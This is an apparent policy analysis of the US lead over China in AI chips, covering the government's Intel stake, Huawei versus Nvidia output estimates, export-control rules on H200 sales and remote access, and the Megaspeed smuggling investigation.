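In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of Intel for nearly $9 billion, using CHIPS Act grants it had promised but not yet paid and money from the Secure Enclave award. It bought about 433 million shares at $20.47 each. At the closing price of $57.45 on November 18, 2026, they would have been worth about $25 billion, even after a steep fall that autumn. The government agreed not to take a board seat and, with some exceptions, to vote with the board. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

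In September 2026, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies that matter to national security, was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds AI data centers. The loan would be the office's largest, and the money would go to American production of data center components rather than to a new data center. In the past, the office mostly backed rare earths, other critical minerals and drones. *AI烧钱烧到五角大楼坐不住，50亿美元加码基础设施* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the Wall Street Journal story that reported the talks.

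Fluidstack began in London and has moved its headquarters to New York. Its two latest funding rounds raised about $2.3 billion, less than half the proposed loan. One part of the Pentagon might lend to Fluidstack even though another part has banned one of its partners, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk. The loan could still make sense if it pays for scarce power or cooling equipment, but the public description doesn't include any commitment to give the Pentagon some of that equipment, or any computing capacity, in return.

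The lending office can provide more than $200 billion over the next few years, and in some deals it can take shares or the right to buy them. Intel may therefore be the first of many suppliers in which the government owns shares.

### Would American plants give the government assured access?

Chew makes the usual case for domestic plants, that they shorten the time from design to finished weapon, remove single points of failure abroad and let the Pentagon see who handled its chips. He is selling Intel's services, but the first two points are hard to dispute for custom chips. An American plant would also keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, which matters more than any of his three points.

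One plant could also easily meet the government's needs. If the government spent its whole $9 billion request on Blackwell racks at $3.5 million each, it could buy about 2,600 racks with 185,000 accelerators, which need 370,000 dies. At 40 good dies per wafer, the order would take about 9,300 wafers. A plant making 20,000 wafers a month could finish them in two weeks. The actual order would be smaller because part of the $9 billion is for buildings.

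But a plant in Arizona doesn't reserve those two weeks for the government. According to CNAS, customers had booked all the capacity of TSMC's fourth Arizona plant before construction began. The government would have to wait its turn or use its legal powers to go first. Its 10% stake in Intel doesn't solve this either, because the stake gives it 10% of the profits but no wafers, unlike the guaranteed share of output that the National Academies committee proposed.

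Chips made in the United States also don't always qualify as trusted. TSMC's Arizona plant is Taiwanese-owned, so it can't supply custom military chips that require an accredited supplier unless the Pentagon grants a waiver. This restriction matters less for Nvidia accelerators because they are commercial chips.

A more serious objection is that until packaging and memory plants open in the US, a Taiwan crisis would leave Arizona producing wafers that nobody could turn into accelerators in large numbers. A packaging plant would probably do more for assured access now than another wafer plant. Packaging, testing and mask making together account for only 10% to 20% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, so the next dollar of public money might achieve more in packaging. High-bandwidth memory is a harder problem because nobody makes it in the US in quantity.

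The old Trusted Foundry program ran into trouble when IBM sold its plants. The government's stake in Intel makes a similar sale expensive for Intel, because the government would then have the right to buy cheap shares. But the government also now profits if its own agencies and contractors choose Intel over TSMC or Samsung. Individual purchasing officers gain nothing from the share price, so ordinary orders probably won't change much. The greater risk is that senior officials might keep paying for a process that falls behind, or press private companies to use it, because abandoning it would mean a public loss. A stockpile of finished accelerators would avoid that problem and would work in a blockade, although it would age fairly quickly.

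## How far ahead is the United States in AI chips, and what keeps it there?

American companies design the chips that provide nearly all of the AI computing power sold. In 2026 Nvidia alone will probably ship about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The US lead is smaller when measured by where the chips end up. The US doesn't lead in manufacturing, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and its main American rivals design.

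### Measures of the lead

Many of the figures here come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how many AI chips companies make and who gets them. It works mainly from company revenue, analyst estimates, press reports and customs records. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion doesn't account for memory, networking or software. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

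| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold, by designer (late 2025) | 97% | 3% |
| Where computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Speed of the newest chip (H100 = 1) | about 9 (Nvidia Rubin) | 0.5 (Huawei Ascend 950) |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
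| Manufacturing of leading AI chips | small (most are made in Taiwan) | small |

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Adding smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, to these five would probably raise China's share to about 4%.

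China has more computing power than its own chipmakers sell because it also buys foreign chips, legally and illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, gives a lower figure for ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025 and five American companies holding 71%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in gigawatts and puts China's share at about 11%. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese-made chips use more electricity for the same work.

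China's share also depends on whether rented chips are counted. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth to a seventh of the world's stock. This consists of 904,000 in Chinese-made chips, about 460,000 in legal imports, about 452,000 in smuggled chips and just over a million rented in data centers abroad. Without the rented chips, the total falls to 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to Epoch's 10%. The rented portion is the most uncertain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

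Neither the United States nor China leads in manufacturing AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China probably makes a larger share of its own accelerators at home than the US does, although those chips are much weaker.

None of these measures shows how much computing power a government can use. In May 2026, US intelligence agencies were short of chips even though the United States had most of the world's AI computing power.

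### How the chips compare

The makers' own specifications put Huawei's newest chip well behind all the main American ones:

| Chip | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 | 4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 288 | 8 |
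| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | 2.5 | 186 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 9 | 288 | 22 as announced, 19.2 as of November 2026 |

Huawei planned to ship the Ascend 950DT in the last quarter of 2026. It does half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, but its memory is faster, which often matters more when a model is generating an answer. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300, a later version of Blackwell, about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory speed per dollar, so Huawei's chip might be fairly good value for generating long answers.

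Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory to use it in every chip, so it saves the faster memory for the 950DT, which generates the answer to a user's prompt. The 950PR has the same processor but slower, more plentiful memory. It is designed to process the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic.

Huawei's chips also use much more power than Nvidia's. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 older Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. It does about 1.7 times as many calculations, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy.

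A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia looks a little worse on power efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each, while a Blackwell rack uses about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The comparison is rough because the site has older Ascend chips and may not use all of its power.

### Total computing power in 2026

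Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 1.07 million are versions of the 950, at roughly 0.5 H100-equivalents each, and 430,000 are the older 910C, at about 0.77 each. Together they provide about 0.88 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, mostly B300s and Rubins, which provide 23 million H100-equivalents.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
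|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips to match Nvidia's total. Even using the estimates in Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

The gap is narrower when measured by memory speed instead of calculations. Huawei's 2026 chips can together read about 3.9 million terabytes per second. If every Nvidia chip were only as fast as a B300, Nvidia's chips would together read about 47 million, so Huawei's total would be about 8% of Nvidia's. The real percentage is lower because Nvidia's Rubin chips have faster memory.

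Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, while an Nvidia rack links 72. A full SuperPoD has about 4,100 H100-equivalents, as much as six to seven Rubin racks with about 640 each. But all 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data to each other at full speed at the same time, while data for a distant chip in a SuperPoD has to pass through several shared and possibly congested connections.

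Mixture-of-experts models suit this design because they send many very small messages, so the width of each link matters less. With good software, Huawei could spread the models' sub-networks over many chips and keep most of the traffic local. It hasn't published the figures needed to tell how well this works.

Clustering can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, but it can't increase the number of calculations they can perform per second. Even if Huawei's chips never waited and Nvidia's did useful work only 30% of the time, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 6.9 million fully used ones, still nearly eight times Huawei's total.

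### What Washington has been aiming for

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel created by Congress, recommended that the US stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and have several sources of leading-edge manufacturing at home. The US had met the first goal for accelerators by 2026, since Huawei's newest chip was slower than an Nvidia chip from two generations earlier. China is similarly far behind in manufacturing, but much of that gap is due to TSMC rather than an American company.

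The Biden administration replaced this goal in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The new goal doesn't specify how large the lead should be, so officials can't say when they have met it. Under it, nearly any gain for China is a problem, which makes the argument for export restrictions much stronger.

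In March 2025 President Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the US could be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI and other critical technologies (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). Kratsios has said that protecting the lead is not enough and the government also has "a duty to promote American technological leadership". In July 2025 an executive order set up a program to export packages of American chips, models and software. One early deal would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

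The goals can conflict because selling more chips abroad spreads American technology but leaves fewer for American buyers while supply is short. Egan, of CNAS, wants to resolve this by keeping the most powerful computing in the US and its closest allies and offering other partners something less powerful.

Huawei has few chips to offer for now, though supporters of US exports worry that countries will buy from it instead. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, has said it has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

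### Better suppliers

American companies' access to foreign suppliers probably explains most of the gap with Huawei. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, while the best process that SMIC, China's main foundry, runs in volume fits 113 million. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

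Huawei's chips are a useful test because the designer stayed the same while the suppliers changed. The 910C used processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei designed the 950 mainly for SMIC and cut each of its two dies from about 665 square millimeters to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. Epoch counts the 950 as about 0.5 H100-equivalents, down from 0.77 for the 910C. Part of that drop may come from the conversion, since the 910C doesn't run 8-bit calculations natively and Epoch has to use a different figure for it. But the 950 is slower on any reasonable count, which is unusual for a new flagship chip.

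Memory matters even more. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. Huawei's real output is much larger than this implies because it has a stockpile of foreign memory, some smuggled memory and the 950PR.

### Revenue and the yearly product cycle

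Nvidia expects far more revenue from AI chips than Huawei does. In March 2026, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang estimated that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026.

This money pays for research, but research spending alone doesn't explain the lead. Huawei reported spending about $25 billion on research in 2024, roughly twice Nvidia's $12.9 billion in its fiscal 2025. Huawei's total also covers phones, networks and other products, so it may have spent less than Nvidia on AI chips, but it could have shifted more of its budget to them if money had been the main obstacle. Nvidia's revenue may help more by letting it book scarce supplies early. Epoch's model assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in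 2026.

Nvidia also releases new chips every year, so competitors have to catch up with a product that keeps improving, though the schedule does slip. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin by the fall of 2026 but hadn't booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and its densest racks for Rubin Ultra, the next version, may not arrive until 2028.

A competitor can also copy a yearly schedule. In June 2026, Huawei promised annual releases, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026), and its published plan already included a new Ascend chip every year through 2030. A yearly cycle helps only if the next chip can be much better, and that depends on the foundry and the memory makers.

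### Software that ties customers to Nvidia

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have years of code and experience invested in it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Software can greatly change how fast a chip runs AI models. On the same Nvidia rack, one common program for running models produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second on each chip, and another produced 9,228. So a Huawei chip that looks half as good as an Nvidia chip on paper could do much worse than that in practice, or somewhat better if Huawei's software improves.

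Huawei is spending about $2.1 billion a year for five years on software and its developer community, according to IEEE ComSoc, and has released much of CANN for anyone to modify. Chinese AI companies also have a strong reason to help fix it, since they can't get all the Nvidia chips they want. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the software gap no longer prevents large training runs, though it may still make them slower and more expensive.

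Very large customers also depend less on CUDA. Google and Amazon can pay engineers to write software for their own chips, but a small government office with a few racks can't.

### Immigrants and public research

About 40% of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the US were born abroad, according to a 2020 estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was born in Taiwan, as was Lisa Su, who led AMD's recovery after 2014. It is hard to say how much smaller the US lead would be without immigration. Tighter visa rules would probably take years to affect the chips on sale. They might also move some jobs abroad rather than end them, since American chip design companies already have large teams there.

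Public research mattered a great deal in the past. The Pentagon was closely involved in developing the fin-shaped transistor, which TSMC and other foundries later used for most advanced chips. But foreign companies can also use published results, so such research helps the US keep its lead only if American companies or friendly suppliers are better at turning it into products.

The Pentagon now plays a much smaller part in chip research. The National Academies committee wrote that the department had moved toward security and specialized military needs and no longer sets the industry's research agenda. DARPA has budgeted $430 million for a center that works on stacking different kinds of chips on top of each other, about as much as Nvidia spent on research every 12 days in fiscal 2025. The center could still be worth having, because companies may neglect techniques that won't be useful for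 a decade, but it isn't the reason Nvidia's Rubin is faster than Huawei's Ascend chips.

Foreign suppliers seem to best explain why American chips beat Chinese ones. Nvidia's lead over other American companies, which use the same foundry, seems to come more from its revenue, schedule and software.

### How much the lead depends on Nvidia

Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the computing power that the five large designers sold in late 2025. A serious flaw in one of its chips could therefore slow the whole American industry. Nvidia has already had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and its future racks are more complicated.

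American chips other than Nvidia's have become an alternative for some buyers. Google's main chip partner, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those TPUs equal 2 million H100s in computing power, twice the total of the quarter before and about a third of Nvidia's average quarter in 2026. Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its own chips. Anthropic is a large outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that two Anthropic sites had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026, nearly as many chips as Huawei will make all year.

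The alternatives couldn't quickly replace Nvidia. In the last quarter of 2025, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 1.42 million H100-equivalents, less than half of Nvidia's total. If Nvidia had lost half its output, the other three would have had to more than double theirs to make up the difference. The loss would have freed some of TSMC's production lines, but it takes months to make a chip.

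Competition among chip designers also doesn't reduce dependence on Taiwan, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for wafers and packaging. A government that bought chips from all four companies would have some protection against a bad Nvidia design or a dispute with Nvidia, but almost none against a blockade of Taiwan.

Classified networks also have fewer chips to choose from than the market as a whole. An agency can buy Nvidia or AMD machines for its own facilities, but Google and Amazon mostly rent out their TPUs and Trainiums through their clouds. Before an agency can switch chips, the AI company has to make its model run on the new one, and OpenAI hadn't done that for the agencies waiting for Grace Blackwell in May.

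### Is China catching up?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argued that the US lead was growing. It estimated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It projected that Huawei's total output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the think tank considered very generous assumptions.

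Huawei did better than expected in 2025. Epoch estimates that it made 800,000 chips that year, which matches the generous assumption and is twice the highest public estimate at the time. But much of that output relied on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled. It will likely make 1.5 million chips in 2026, well short of two million.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave the more worrying forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Huawei. Making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and SMIC would have enough advanced capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026. Huawei was also building its own plants.

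Both forecasts could be right, since SMIC could have enough wafers while Huawei lacks the memory to go with them. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly, from about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025 to perhaps 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

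Huawei has since raised its target for the Ascend 960, due in late 2027. In 2025 it said the chip would do 4 quadrillion 4-bit calculations per second, twice as many as the 950, according to specifications published by Converge Digest. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* reports that the version Huawei was describing in 2026 would do 8 quadrillion. Rubin does about 35 quadrillion, so its advantage over the 960 would shrink from about nine times to a little over four. The planned 8-bit speed didn't change, so the improvement helps only models that work well with 4-bit numbers, and Huawei still has to make the chip in volume.

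Huawei's larger bet is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits to get around SMIC's limits. Huawei is trying it first in phones, whose chips are small and cool. Its first AI chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia plans to stack layers that TSMC makes with a much finer process. China is strong in packaging and can still import many of the machines it needs for a two-layer chip. But joining two large, hot AI dies is much harder than joining phone dies, because a defect in either one can ruin both.

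People who say that China is catching up often mean its home market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia sold 678,000 AI accelerators in China (34% of the market), 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei sold 572,000 (28%), according to Yeniçağ's *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*. Huawei says it has passed Nvidia there. The sales figures count chips, so they don't show that Huawei's are as good, and Chinese companies are buying Huawei's chips partly because they can't get better ones.

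China is short of AI chips, and more power plants won't fix that, though some people expect electricity to decide its contest with the US. Heffernan, an investor, estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. He also points out that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the US in 2025. Cheap, plentiful power does make inefficient chips more practical to run.

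China could also fall further behind in total and still have enough chips for some dangerous uses. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and Huawei's 2026 output would fill about ten data centers the size of the one in Inner Mongolia. A 26-fold lead matters most for work that needs enormous numbers of chips at once, such as serving hundreds of millions of users or running many large experiments, and much less when a military wants one good model for hacking or choosing targets.

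## Do export controls protect the American lead?

Export controls probably protect the American lead, but they have large gaps. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies in early 2026 came from chips that were smuggled or rented in other countries. The Commerce Department moved against the renting in November 2026. Earlier that year, it had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 fairly powerful chips to China, though few of them seem to have reached the mainland.

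### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports to a given country or company need a license. Its rules also cover chips that foreign plants make with American technology, such as the processors TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. How BIS reviews applications matters as much as the license requirement. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly every sale, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each one.

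Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so it scores about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. Most chips can do twice as many calculations on numbers half as long, so their scores are about the same whichever length is used.

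### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export AI chips to China. It applied the rule to the whole country because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the military access to the best commercial AI, which makes sanctions on the military alone ineffective. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, set out this reasoning in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

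The first version of the controls covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections and sold the result in China as the H800, which had the same score. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, chipmakers could also understate the connection speed or make it adjustable after sale, and buyers could make up for weak chips by using more of them.

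BIS dropped the connection test a year later (Access Partnership, *Access Alert*) and added a test of performance per square millimeter, so that companies couldn't get around the threshold by selling one big chip as several small ones. The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 organizations to its Entity List, a list of buyers who need a license for American goods (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*).

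The Biden administration's last and broadest attempt to control chip exports was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and covered the parameters of some closed AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so for a year and a half exporters weren't sure which parts still applied.

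### Selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US would get 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, which is more than three times the export-control threshold.

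BIS made the change official on January 15, 2026, in its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions included the following:

- The seller has to show that American customers can get enough of the chip, and that production for China won't take foundry capacity away from them.
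- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the shipments of the same chip to American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the US has to test the chips before export.

The US collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way to China, according to the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

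Between December 2025 and May 2026 chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 (Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as somewhat more, so the approved chips would have at least matched everything Huawei will make in 2026.

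The US approved sales of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The New York Times visited the listed address of another approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building (Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*). New Matrix's owners have ties to an investment firm that the US has restricted. These approvals suggest that the reviews weren't very thorough, though they don't show that the chips would have gone to the military.

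None of the H200 chips had arrived by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which made each company keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

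Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. It announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Buyers may not have paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the reported count may be too high.

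### The rental gap

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100 chips could legally rent thousands of them in another company's data center in Malaysia. The controls restricted shipments to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere but didn't cover rented capacity (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). BIS had held for nearly twenty years that selling computing power over the internet wasn't an export (Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties (CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*).

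The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The rule regulates the chips, which avoids the question of whether renting them out is an export. A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

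"Significant" means access to more than 12 million TPP, either in one data center or across several linked ones (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). That isn't much computing power, especially with new chips:

| Chip | TPP score | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 40,000 | about 300 |
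| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 85 |

A Chinese customer therefore reaches the limit with little more than one Vera Rubin rack. It could stay under the limit by renting small blocks in data centers with no links between them. But the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent would require more than 1,300 such sites, and a large training run needs its chips connected anyway.

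The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, its owner needs a license. Operators already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. This could be a large gap. ByteDance runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems for TikTok and also develops AI models, and a data center owner may find it hard to tell which of the two a customer is running.

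The rule probably doesn't reach Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States, since nobody exports those chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed it on January 12, 2026 (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), and senators from both parties have sponsored their own version.

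### Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Since November 19, sellers have also needed a license to send advanced chips to or within these five countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS picked the countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and it can add more countries. The requirement doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US, as long as the seller reports the shipment. This favors American cloud companies, whether or not BIS intended it. Microsoft can keep filling a data center in Malaysia, while each sale to a Malaysian competitor needs a license.

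BIS also threatens import restrictions and a worse status under the export rules for countries whose governments tolerate evasion. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS might still change the details.

*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country in addition to the five that BIS names, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. The Emirates seem to be included because the new rule restored an older license requirement for a wider group of countries. The administration had already agreed to large Nvidia exports to the Emirates, so the list of preapproved companies may matter a lot there.

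Another part of the rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to treat an unfamiliar customer's advanced chip as harmless. It is meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips through companies in other countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers based in Israel unless they already have approval.

### What the Megaspeed case says about enforcement

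The controls depend on exporters to check their own customers. One of Nvidia's customers is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with data centers in Malaysia.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, and said he hadn't thought Megaspeed was doing so (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

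The best physical evidence is a system with 72 Blackwell chips that Bloomberg reported at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Its maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and said the equipment shouldn't have ended up in Shanghai, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*. Gigabyte hasn't publicly named the customer. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, but such a list does little if a server maker sells to a company that isn't on it.

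Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and later inspected the company in person, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation (NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026)). American intelligence officials suspect that Alice Huang was working for Beijing. Justice has also subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter said the department doesn't see the company as a target (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

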